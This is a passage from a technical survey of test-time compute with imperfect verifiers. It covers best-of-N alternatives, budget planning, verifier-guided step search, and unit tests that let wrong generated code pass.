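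The counts of individual decisions are stronger evidence. An unsafe action can be chosen in two ways. The verifier may predict the violation but score the action's progress highly enough to outweigh it, which is a result of the scoring rule and can happen even with perfect predictions. Or the verifier may predict no violation at all. To isolate these missed violations, the researchers took saved decisions made under position noise, discarded every action with a predicted violation, and chose the remaining action with the best task score. The number of decisions that led to a missed violation rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. In separate runs with the original scoring rule, missed violations rose from 17 to 50 when the predicted arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. Stricter filtering on the same predictions cannot remove these actions, because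 the verifier predicted no violation for them.

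## Selection rules and sample budgets that limit the loss

A developer with only an imperfect verifier can still decide how many candidates to draw and how much the verifier's scores should influence which one is selected. In best-of-N, N controls both, but newer selection rules let the developer set them separately.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues propose a three-step selection rule with two settings. N sets the amount of compute, and β sets how far selection may depart from the generator's ordinary answers.

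1. Normalize: draw N candidates, score them, and find the cutoff at which max(0, (score − cutoff)/β) averages 1 over the batch.
2. Weight: give every answer the weight max(0, (score − cutoff)/β), so that answers below the cutoff get zero.
3. Reject: go through up to N further candidates, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any answer could have. Return the first one accepted. If none is, return one more ordinary draw.

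Suppose a generator produces four answers equally often, with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4 and the weights are 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Dividing these by 3, the weight of a perfect score, gives acceptance probabilities of 83%, 33%, 17% and 0%. The rule accepts one draw in three on average and returns the top-scoring answer 62.5% of the time. With β = 0.05, the cutoff rises to 0.7 and the rule returns only the top answer. A very large β leaves the generator's distribution almost unchanged.

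An answer's weight is how often the rule returns it divided by how often the generator produces it. In the example, the weight is at most 3, however large N becomes. If a wrong answer with a perfect score turns up once in 10,000 draws, the rule returns it about 3 times in 10,000, while best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time.

This cap produces a floor under performance. As in the bound for best-of-N, ε is the reward model's error and C measures how far the target departs from the generator. Once N is larger than roughly the maximum reward divided by β, the loss against the target is, up to a constant, at most

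√C × ε + β × C + ε²/β

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too much trust in the scores. N does not appear in the bound. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, each is about 0.03, and the rule needs roughly 300 candidates. The two terms in the best-of-N bound were each 0.1 at the best N, about 100. Cutting the reward model's error tenfold would shrink the new bound tenfold, but the best-of-N bound less than fivefold. Huang and colleagues also prove that, when C is 16 or more, every selection rule loses at least a quarter of √C × ε on some task, so no rule can have a much better guarantee.

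If the rule's accuracy starts above the floor, adding candidates can lower it, but not below the floor. The best β depends on C and ε, which developers rarely know, so they have to tune β on tasks with known answers.

The measured gains varied with the reward model. On GSM8K with the weak OASST reward model, where best-of-8,192 had lowered accuracy by 5.6%, InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. This gain is within the margin of error, so the rule prevented the loss but barely improved accuracy. With two of the three better reward models, its improvement over a single answer on MMLU and MATH was 3 to 7 percentage points larger than best-of-N's. With the third, it did no better than best-of-N on any task. Many of these differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the new rule, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but kept best-of-N at 8,192 candidates.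 Their theory predicts little difference between the two methods on right-or-wrong tasks like these.

### Softer selection, and finding the peak

Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. With the four scores above and λ = 5, it picks the top answer 72% of the time and the lowest 2% of the time. It needs no extra model, but the user has to choose λ.

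Khattar and colleagues tried it on their simulated robot, with 75 candidate actions per decision and four values of the setting. No value was best for both safe completion and violations under every kind of simulator error, and they call the mitigation modest.

Khalaf and colleagues add a variant called Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with the result as N. Its only setting is μ. The method is meant to efficiently approximate the distribution that reaches a given average proxy score with the least KL divergence from the generator. Sampling from that distribution directly would require scoring every possible continuation of a text. When scores are percentiles, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 of the minimum. It does not protect against the reward model's errors. In their experiments, true reward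 rose and then fell as μ increased, just as it did with N.

The HedgeTune algorithm limits the loss by looking for the setting where true reward peaks. It takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the peak. For soft best-of-N, the peak is where true reward and proxy percentile are uncorrelated among the answers the rule returns at that setting. Beyond that point, selecting more strongly for proxy score makes the returned answers worse.

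Suppose answers between the 50th and 99th percentiles of proxy score are right and all others are wrong, including the top 1%. Best-of-N is then right with probability 0.99^N − 0.5^N, which peaks at 93% with 6 candidates and falls to 37% with 100. HedgeTune would return 6. Soft best-of-N with a very large batch and the best λ reaches only 90.5%, so in this example best-of-6 is slightly more accurate and needs far fewer samples.

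*Whether or Where?* (2026) justifies a simpler stopping rule, which is to increase N until one more candidate no longer helps. Going from N candidates to N + 1 changes expected quality by the sum, over all score percentiles u, of u^N × (1 − u) times the change in quality at u. As N grows, the factor u^N shrinks fastest at low percentiles. If quality first rises with the score and then falls, the rising part therefore loses influence faster than the falling part, so once an extra candidate stops helping, no later one will help. The rule can fail when quality is averaged over prompts. If quality peaks at one percentile for easy prompts and at another for hard ones, the combined curve may change direction several times. Calibrating each group separately avoids this problem.

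Both methods need true scores for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once from a stronger model or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune then finds the peak as measured by that model's scores. In their runs with trained proxies, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ kept true reward at its peak, while true reward under ordinary best-of-N went on to decline. Where the proxy always disagreed with the true reward, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

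### Subtracting an estimate of uncertainty

InferenceTimePessimism limits all departures from the generator equally, even when the reward model is right about an answer. Yu and colleagues argue that this is too conservative and adjust individual scores instead. Their method, "caution", trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the generator. The network predicts those features badly on unfamiliar answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each candidate's score and returns the candidate with the highest result.

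Training the network takes prompts and generated answers but no labels. Scoring a candidate takes two more network passes, which use about as much compute as running the reward model. Yu and colleagues trained the network only on GSM8K answers and tested it on the three benchmarks where they had seen best-of-N accuracy decline. The table gives accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
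|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward score minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard. On the two harder benchmarks, though, ignoring the reward score altogether worked best, which is a reason to replace the reward model. The penalty helps there mainly by outweighing a misleading score.

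Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000 even though the answer lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Ordinary answers mostly follow the requested format, so a method that prefers familiar answers will also prefer well-formatted ones. Preferring familiar answers could also lower the rank of a correct answer that reaches its result in an unusual way.

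A larger network reproduced the features about twice as accurately, but it also predicted unfamiliar answers well, which lowered accuracy at 512 candidates (78% to 80%, against 81% to 82% for small networks). The weight on the penalty matters less. After both quantities were put on the same scale, penalty weights between 60% and 80% of the total worked about equally well on GSM8K, but choosing that range still required answers already labeled correct or incorrect.

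### Equal scores

When a right and a wrong answer have the same score, any rule that uses only scores returns them in the proportion the generator produces them. With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism and soft best-of-N therefore cannot exceed the verifier's precision, which was 67% in the earlier example. These methods can still stop a search from selecting for the reward model's worst errors. Caution also uses information from inside the reward model, but this information reflects how familiar an answer looks, not whether it is correct.

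If the verifier's information is fixed, the remaining savings come from budget choices about which models to sample, how often to sample them, and how much checking to do.

### Planning from a small labelled pilot

Developers usually make these choices by rules of thumb, such as always using the strongest model. Iyengar proposes SPLIT, which bases them on data from a pilot. The pilot typically has 8 to 64 candidates for each of a set of calibration tasks, with the verifier's verdict and a correctness label for each candidate.

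SPLIT uses the pilot to estimate how difficulty varies across tasks, fitting a distribution to the number of correct candidates per task instead of using the average. It also estimates the verifier's true and false positive rates, which it can allow to vary from task to task. Finally, it estimates correlation, since two models tend to fail on the same problems and a judge that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again. On MATH, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B across problems have a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two models would add about 5 percentage points if their failures were independent. SPLIT predicted a gain of 2.4 points, and the actual gain was 1.6.

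A planner then puts these estimates into the success formula for every configuration on a list (models and their shares, number of verifier calls, acceptance thresholds) and picks the one with the highest predicted success within the budget. This works if the predictions rank the configurations well, even if they are inaccurate. Because the planner picks the highest prediction, the true success of its choice can fall below the best configuration's by at most the difference between their prediction errors. An error that affects every configuration equally cancels out. On MATH, the largest prediction error averaged 11.1 points, but the chosen configuration was only 0.54 points below the best.

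Iyengar calibrated SPLIT on half the tasks of each benchmark and tested it on the other half. Regret is the number of percentage points by which a choice falls short of the best configuration in hindsight. SPLIT's regret was between 0.02 and 0.8 points, while every fixed rule had a regret of at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

| Rule | Highest average regret | Where |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT, best-suited version | 0.8 | CodeContests, simulated verifier |
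| One judge call per answer | 2.6 | GPQA |
| Accept patches rated 50% or higher | 2.6 | SWE-bench Verified |
| Submit a random attempt unchecked | 3.6 | SWE-bench Verified |
| Nine judge calls per answer | 3.8 | GPQA |
| Always the strongest model | 12.7 | MATH, simulated verifier |
| Most accurate model per unit of cost | 20.7 | MATH, simulated verifier |

The large losses on MATH partly reflect very small budgets. A budget of four units was too small for even one sample from Llama-3-70B, so the rule "always the strongest model" submitted nothing, while SPLIT drew three samples from the 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36% of the problems. With real tests on CodeContests, always using the strongest model lost 0.94 points and SPLIT lost 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance.

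SPLIT's loss depends on which version is used. On SWE-bench Verified, the version that assumed the same verifier error rates for every issue lost 2.4 points, almost as much as the fixed threshold. The version that let the rates vary by issue lost 0.33 points, and choosing between the two automatically lost 0.56.

SWE-bench Verified also shows why one threshold cannot suit every budget. Filtering a single attempt at the 50% threshold lowered the score by about 7 points. SPLIT used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. However, its options did not include submitting the highest-scoring attempt. With 16 attempts, that rule resolved 4.4 points more than the best of the three thresholds tested, which submitted nothing when no attempt passed.

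With an accept-or-reject verifier, sampling can also stop at the first acceptance. In simulations based on measured CodeContests error rates, stopping there gave about the same success while spending 5% to 25% less. Moving the savings to unsolved tasks and choosing models again after each rejection raised success by 0.56 points over the fixed plan. The gain was small because most of the tasks were too hard for every model, and the public tests rarely accepted a wrong program.

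### When a fitted curve forecasts better

SPLIT does less well at predicting the success rate itself. A power law fitted to the first few points, with no model of the verifier, predicted coverage slightly better, with an average error of 2.6 points against 3.3 for SPLIT at up to 8,192 samples. The power law also did better when the system submitted the highest-scoring patch.

SPLIT was more accurate than the power law where false acceptances flatten the curve. On SWE-bench Verified with a fixed threshold, its average error was 2.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the power law. With real code tests, its advantage was only about half a point. Both methods failed when Iyengar used a few of the oldest SWE-bench systems to predict the success of a pool that included much stronger, newer ones. A developer therefore has to run the pilot on the models they will use, and run a new pilot whenever the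 generator changes.

### Certifying a measured curve

Instead of forecasting, a developer can measure accuracy at every N up to some limit and pick a budget from the resulting curve. But if the curve has 64 points, the highest may be highest by chance, and a confidence interval calculated for that point alone doesn't account for the other 63. Choosing safely requires a confidence band that covers the whole curve at once. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculate that a standard fixed design needs 192,000 generated answers to certify 64 budgets on 100 questions to within about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence.

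The paired audit, which needs fewer resources than their other method, relies on a benchmark being a fixed list of questions. At N = 64, about three quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer is correct comes from differences in question difficulty. A design that picks questions at random is subject to this variance, but the audit avoids it by visiting every question equally often.

The audit still has to measure the variance that remains within each question. It draws two independent sequences of answers per question and checks whether the two selected answers are both right or both wrong. If selection is right with probability q, the results differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of a single result. When q is 98%, only about 4% of pairs differ, so the band narrows quickly. The first answers in each sequence also serve as the smaller batches, and later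 sequences can be shorter once the band is narrow enough at the larger budgets.

Few of the answers need labels, because the selected answer changes only when a new one outscores all earlier ones. If there are no ties, this happens at position k with probability 1/k, so a sequence of 64 answers needs fewer than five labels on average.

Sarkar and Baichoo tested the audit on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, using the model gpt-6-luna. The verifier score was the model's average log-probability for the tokens of its own answer. Certifying the curve took 79,133 answers and 6,160 labels, but the grader had to judge only 256 distinct answers because many repeated. Generation cost $1.91, compared with $4.61 for the fixed design.

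On 185 stored sets of scored answers, the audit needed a median of 26% fewer answers at 64 budgets than the rival that needed the fewest. But when the required precision was only about 6 points, the audit needed more answers than the rival on every set, because its first two complete rounds alone used more than a fixed design needed.

Those stored curves also show only small declines of the kind described in the previous section. The median curve came within about 3 points of its best by 10 candidates. At 64 candidates, none of the 217 curves in the full collection was more than about 3 points below its best.

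A certificate covers only the sample budgets that were tested. An answer that appears once in about 700 draws and outscores everything else would win 9% of batches of 64. That would move the end of the curve by more than the band allows, so a valid audit has to draw enough answers to rule it out. A rarer answer of this kind could still ruin selection from 10,000 candidates. The certificate also covers only the listed questions. Extending it to unseen questions of the same kind, at a further 5% risk of error, would widen the band by about 20 points on each side with 100 questions, or 3 points with about 4,000.

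On the MMLU-Pro questions, coverage rose from 73.6% with one answer to 96.0% with 64, while best-of-N accuracy rose only to 76.7%. The bands show with at least 90% confidence that the gap at 64 candidates is more than 12 points. No choice of N up to 64 brings accuracy close to the 96.0% coverage, because the model's confidence in its own answers does not identify most of the correct ones that extra sampling finds.

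## Step-by-step search guided by a verifier

All of these rules apply only to complete answers, so the model still finishes a solution that goes wrong in its second step before the verifier scores it. Step-by-step search uses the verifier to score partial solutions. It can find correct solutions that independent sampling would almost never produce, but the verifier's errors then affect which solutions the model finishes.

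*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes a typical beam search. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the generator writes 16 versions of the first step. The verifier scores them, and the system keeps the best four. The generator then writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 again. This repeats until the solutions are complete, and the system chooses among the 16 final answers.

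Unlike beam search, which deletes the paths it drops, Monte Carlo tree search keeps them in memory. It picks a promising partial solution, adds a step, has the generator finish the solution, and scores the result. It then updates the average score of every partial solution along that path, so a branch that scored badly at first can still be chosen later. However, each update requires a full completion.

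### Scoring unfinished work

Two kinds of trained verifier can score partial solutions. An outcome value model learns from solutions marked right or wrong by their final answer, and estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps, which often mark whether each step is correct. The two are not always clearly different in practice, because some PRMs get their labels by having the generator finish a partial solution many times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer.

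A correct step may still make no progress. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that restates the problem or lists its constraints without finding a strategy. Such steps can score highly for correctness even though the model is unlikely to reach a correct solution from there.

### Gains and errors both compound

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the generator gets each one right half the time, and any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. Only one complete attempt in 1,024 succeeds, so independent sampling takes about 10,000 steps per success. With a perfect step verifier, the generator needs two tries per step on average, or 20 steps in total. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that this saving can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

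Now suppose half of the proposed steps are correct, the verifier accepts 95% of correct steps and 5% of wrong ones, and the system redraws each step until one passes. An accepted step is right 95% of the time, so a ten-step solution is valid with probability 0.95^10, or 60%. For thirty steps, the probability is 21%. If a verifier with the same error rates checked only complete ten-step solutions, accuracy could not exceed 1.8%, because the verifier would multiply the odds of correctness by 19 once instead of at every step.

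Beam search can drop the last valid path, which no later score can bring back. It can also keep a dead end, whose continuations then take up part of the beam in every later round. These continuations often score well for the same mistaken reason, so the beam can fill up with variations of one wrong solution.

A wider beam tolerates more verifier errors. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyzes a search that keeps w partial solutions at each step. The search loses every valid path only if at least w dead ends outscore all the valid paths, whereas with w = 1 a single overrated dead end is enough. But the chance of keeping a valid path to the end is still the product of the chances at each step, so it falls with each added step. Drawing more candidates per step makes a valid continuation more likely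 to appear, but it also adds dead ends that the verifier might overrate. The second effect is worse with a weak generator, because most of its candidates are dead ends.

### Guided search against repeated sampling

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, using Google's PaLM 2-S* and budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets but often worse than best-of-N at large ones. On the easiest two of five difficulty levels, its accuracy fell as the budget grew. On the third and fourth levels it consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest level no method made much progress. Some of beam search's solutions ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the process reward model (PRM). A variant that looked several steps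 ahead before scoring generally did worst at the same budget.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar reversal with two other generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and MATH. It tested beam search guided by outcome value models and by PRMs. Guided search had higher coverage than plain repeated sampling when it produced only a few solutions, but the lead shrank as the number grew, and by 16 solutions guided search had fallen behind. The pattern appeared with both generators, both benchmarks and both kinds of verifier. Generating more candidates at each step did not help and sometimes lowered coverage.

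In 77% to 89% of the failures, valid partial solutions were available, but the verifier ranked them too low to be kept. These selection errors were worse on harder problems and on problems unlike the verifier's training data.

The comparison matched the methods by number of finished solutions, which favored guided search because it drew eight candidates for every path it kept and so used more compute. But the comparison also measured coverage, which favors independent sampling because it counts a correct solution even if no available verifier could pick it out.

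This may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree about hard problems, since guided search can have lower coverage than independent sampling and still give more correct final answers.

*Scaling Flaws* tests two remedies that rely less on the verifier. One adds randomness to the choice of which partial solutions to keep, and the other uses sampled completions as extra evidence. Both improved the selection of partial solutions, but the paper reports gains only for that stage, so the results don't show that a complete search would outperform repeated sampling.

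Newer models have not removed the problem. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own PRM on 23 benchmarks. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, beam search at most 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. The correlation between PRM score and eventual correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search has to act on the less reliable early scores, which best-of-N can ignore.

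Fadeeva and colleagues' results depended heavily on the subject of the problems. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the generator and 7-billion-parameter verifiers trained on MATH problems. The other four benchmarks covered harder mathematics, science, common sense and logic puzzles.

| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average of five benchmarks | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.6% | 56.0% | 47.9% | 587 |
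| Majority vote of 25 | 76.5% | 63.4% | 56.2% | 14,778 |
| Score-weighted vote of 25 | 80.5% | 67.0% | 59.4% | 14,791 |
| Beam search, scored by step correctness | 77.4% | 44.8% | 46.0% | 19,837 |
| Beam search, scored by future success | 80.1% | 64.8% | 58.7% | 12,337 |

Beam search on ScienceQA was 11 points worse than a single unguided sample when steps were scored by correctness, but it nearly matched the weighted vote, with fewer tokens, when they were scored by future success. In a separate test on 100 problems per benchmark, wider beams stayed competitive on MATH, while beam search scored by step correctness began to decline on ScienceQA at a width of about three.

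### How accurate the verifier must be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested how accurate a verifier must be for tree search to help. They simulated verifiers of different quality by randomly reversing a chosen fraction of the true scores. CodeLlama-13B generated database queries and short programs for GSM8K problems. When the verifier was at most 80% accurate, tree search did worse than choosing the best of several complete programs. It began to do better at about 90%, but was at least 10 to 20 times slower. The best real verifier they tested, GPT-4-Turbo, ranked a correct program above a wrong one 94% of the time on GSM8K but only about 76% of the time on database queries.

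The 90% figure applies to random errors and to one version of tree search. A real verifier tends to repeat its errors on similar steps, and its accuracy on complete programs may not carry over to partial ones.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, replace the single threshold with a formula. Let Δ be the average score advantage of a correct step over a wrong one, and σ the standard deviation of the noise in the scores. The largest useful pool of candidates at each step is then roughly

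1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

In their experiments, a beam search of width k extends each of its k paths in k ways, giving k² candidates. An advantage of two standard deviations supports a width of 2, and an advantage of three supports a width of 9.

The tests covered search widths of 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. With a process reward model (PRM), going from width 1 to width 4 raised accuracy from 42.3% to 51.2% for Mistral-7B, from 59.2% to 65.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71.7% to 75.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the score was instead the generator's confidence in its own text, Qwen's accuracy stayed flat, Llama's fell by 5.4 points and Mistral's fell by 3.9.

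These results show that the choice of score can determine whether search helps, but they don't confirm the formula's upper limit, because no PRM-guided search was wide enough to show a decline. The formula also assumes that the pool contains exactly one correct candidate, regardless of its size. If the share of correct candidates instead stays constant and the noise is the same for every candidate, the ROC curve is concave. Dorner and colleagues' result then implies that choosing the top-scoring candidate from a larger pool cannot lower accuracy at that step. Actual declines probably have another cause, such as systematically high scores for fluent but wrong steps.

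*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also makes a theoretical case for using the generator's own probabilities as the score. It proves that the main computation in such a search can grow polynomially with answer length, while the corresponding guarantees for best-of-N can require exponential growth. However, the proof assumes that, at every length, the opening of the correct answer is more probable than any other opening of that length. Under this assumption, always choosing the most probable next token would already produce the correct answer, so the theorem does not cover problems where the generator assigns a higher probability to a mistake.

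### Relying less on the top scores

A search can limit the harm from verifier errors by sometimes keeping lower-scoring paths. Particle filtering, which *Rollout Roulette* (2025) applies to language models, resamples partial solutions with probabilities based on their scores instead of keeping only the best. It can still commit to some paths too early when a PRM is overconfident. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports better results from a version designed to preserve diversity.

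Fadeeva and colleagues' method builds five solutions separately and takes a majority vote. At each step, the generator proposes up to five continuations, and the system accepts each with a probability that depends on its correctness score and its future-success score. With the best of four settings, the method averaged 63.1% on the five benchmarks, 3.7 points more than the weighted vote, while using a similar number of tokens. With the worst setting, it averaged 59.5%, about the same as the weighted vote, so the advantage depends on tuning.

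Joo and Klabjan use beam search but subtract a penalty when the surviving paths resemble one another, since similar paths are likely to share the same scoring error. On MATH-500, this improved on ordinary PRM-guided search by 0.6 to 4.4 points across two generators and two budgets. They also report average gains of 17% to 35%, but these are relative gains, and the averages include two sets of only 30 competition problems each. Accuracy on those sets was low, so a few extra solutions make a large percentage difference.

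Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, moves at random through the tree of partial answers, sometimes adding a step and sometimes deleting the last one, with probabilities set by the generator and the verifier. The search can therefore back out of a path that looked good at first if later steps score poorly. They prove that, for a broad class of verifier errors, this keeps the errors from compounding as answers get longer. They tested VGB on tasks such as matching brackets and writing test cases for Python code, so their results provide little evidence about its accuracy on long mathematical solutions.

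### When guidance is worth using

Step-by-step guidance helps most when correct solutions are rare. In the ten-step example, where one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, a step verifier with t/f of only 2 would do as well as a whole-answer verifier with t/f of 19. If the generator instead gets each step right 95% of the time, 60% of complete attempts succeed, and the step verifier would need a ratio of about 15 to match the same whole-answer verifier. Both step-verifier ratios assume that the verifier's errors are independent from step to step and that each mistake is visible when it occurs, so real step verifiers would need higher ratios. A verifier also cannot select a necessary step that the generator never proposes.

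Guided search is also more useful when the budget is small, because a few independent attempts at a difficult problem may all fail. A well-chosen search method can make a small model competitive with a much larger one. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with PRM-based search was about as accurate as a 32-billion-parameter one on three mathematics datasets. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model outperformed a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. It also finds that the best search strategy depends on the generator, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem. Neither comparison shows that guided search beats independent sampling from the same small model.

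The remaining condition is that scores on partial work predict the final result. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for a prompt under which a model predicts a set of training data well, and scores each partial prompt by the model's prediction error on that data. A partial prompt's error generally predicts the full prompt's error. Beam search over sentences beat best-of-N at every budget when both scored the same number of candidates.

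A developer can check this condition before building a search by taking partial solutions from the intended generator, finishing each one several times, and seeing whether the verifier's scores predict the success rates. The check should cover early steps as well as late ones, since beam search drops paths from the first step on.

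## Unit tests as verifiers of generated code

A half-written program usually cannot run, so code-writing systems mostly check complete candidates. The usual verifier is a set of unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A program can therefore pass every test and still fail on untested inputs.

### How a wrong program passes

One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an early code-writing model, produced a one-line solution that keeps the positive numbers but converts each one to an integer. Given 2.5, −1 and 4, it returns 2 and 4 instead of 2.5 and 4. The benchmark's original tests contain only integers, which the conversion leaves unchanged, so the program passes. HumanEval+ adds tests with decimal numbers, and the program fails them.

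Stroebl and colleagues say they picked this program and nine others at random from those that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Another of the ten, by Code Llama 7B, was supposed to sort number words such as "three" and "one" but silently dropped any word that appeared twice. A third gave the right results but ran too slowly on large inputs.

Some of these failures are debatable. A GPT-3.5 program for finding words of at least four characters fails an added test because it treats the full stop in "long." as part of the word, though the task description does not mention punctuation. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks in both benchmarks are ambiguous about unusual inputs. They expect the ambiguity to affect weak and strong models about equally, but did not test this.

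### Weak models against one attempt by GPT-4o

Stroebl and colleagues tested whether repeated sampling could make up for a weaker model. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier and the extended suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as the standard of correctness. For each model, they had at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ (1,000 for Cohere's Command Light) and 50 per task on MBPP+. The models ranged from Vicuna 7B and CodeGen to the Llama 3.1 family and GPT-4o. All are now outdated, but the mechanism does not depend on the models being current.

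The researchers removed tasks on which the original tests had rejected a program that passed the extended suite. On the remaining 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 321 MBPP+ tasks, the verifier's true positive rate was 100% by construction, so any limit on accuracy came from wrong programs that passed the original tests.

Each model's ceiling, the share of its programs passing the unit tests that were correct, rose roughly in a straight line with its single-sample accuracy, across model families. Many weaker models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy, so they could not match one GPT-4o attempt however many programs they sampled.

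The ceilings of the weakest models are uncertain because on some tasks none of their programs passed. Command Light, for example, had no passing program on a substantial fraction of HumanEval+ tasks even after 1,000 tries, so its precision on those tasks could be anything from zero to 100%.

Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The original tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of the HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the MBPP+ tasks, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on those tasks. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on CodeContests and found a similar pattern, with the public tests accepting no wrong programs on most problems but many on a few. An average error rate can therefore make a test suite look adequate when it is almost useless on some tasks.

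### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Iyengar reanalyzed the HumanEval programs and found what looks like the opposite pattern, with wrong programs from more accurate models tending to pass the original tests more often. Only 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, one of the weakest models, passed, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between this pass rate and single-sample accuracy was 0.97. It was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP+, and the three models tested on CodeContests ranked in the same order on both measures.

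Both papers use the term "false positive rate", but with different denominators. Iyengar uses it for f, the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues use it for the false-positive share, the share of passing programs that are wrong. The precision formula shows how one can rise while the other falls. The table applies Iyengar's two rates to 1,000 programs from each of two imaginary models, one right 5% of the time and the other 85%, and assumes that the tests accept every correct program.

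| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 50 | 850 |
| Wrong programs | 950 | 150 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass (f) | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 14 | 47 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 22% | 5% |

The strong model's wrong programs are about 20 times as likely to pass as the weak model's, but it writes only 0.18 wrong programs per correct one, compared with 19 for the weak model. The false-positive share falls because this ratio shrinks by a factor of about 100, which more than offsets the 20-fold increase in f.

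The tests raise the weak model's accuracy from 5% to a ceiling of 78%, which is still below the strong model's single-sample accuracy of 85%. They raise the strong model's accuracy only to 95%, a much smaller gain. The strong model's f is probably higher because it gets most ordinary inputs right and fails on unusual ones that the tests leave out, whereas the weak model's mistakes show up on ordinary inputs.

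Unit tests have no threshold to reset when the generator gets stronger, as Iyengar points out, so the developer has to change the tests.

### Code quality

Incorrect programs that pass unit tests also tend to be worse in ways the tests don't measure. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to solve HumanEval tasks while following one of several style instructions, such as a naming convention, a limit on line length, or a comment on every line. They drew 50 programs per task for each instruction. Programs that passed only the original tests followed the instructions less often than programs that passed both suites, for every model and on all four reported measures.

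A model that misses part of the task may also be more likely to miss a style instruction. The difference could also come from the tasks, since false positives are more common on hard tasks, where good style may be harder to maintain. Either way, if a developer accepts any code that passes the tests, the code that is more likely to contain a bug will also be harder to read.

### Tests from real repositories

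HumanEval tasks are short exercises, but the same problem occurs in large software projects. The tests for each SWE-bench task are the project's existing tests and those its developers added when they fixed the issue. The developers wrote the new tests to check their own solution and had no reason to anticipate the mistakes an AI system might make.

The public leaderboards built on these tests attract commercial interest. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 212 entries on the SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified leaderboards by September 2025, half of them from companies. The best score on Verified at that time was 76.8%.

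SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected with the help of 93 professional developers. They screened out tasks with vague descriptions and tasks whose tests might reject correct solutions. This screening did not target tests that accept wrong solutions.

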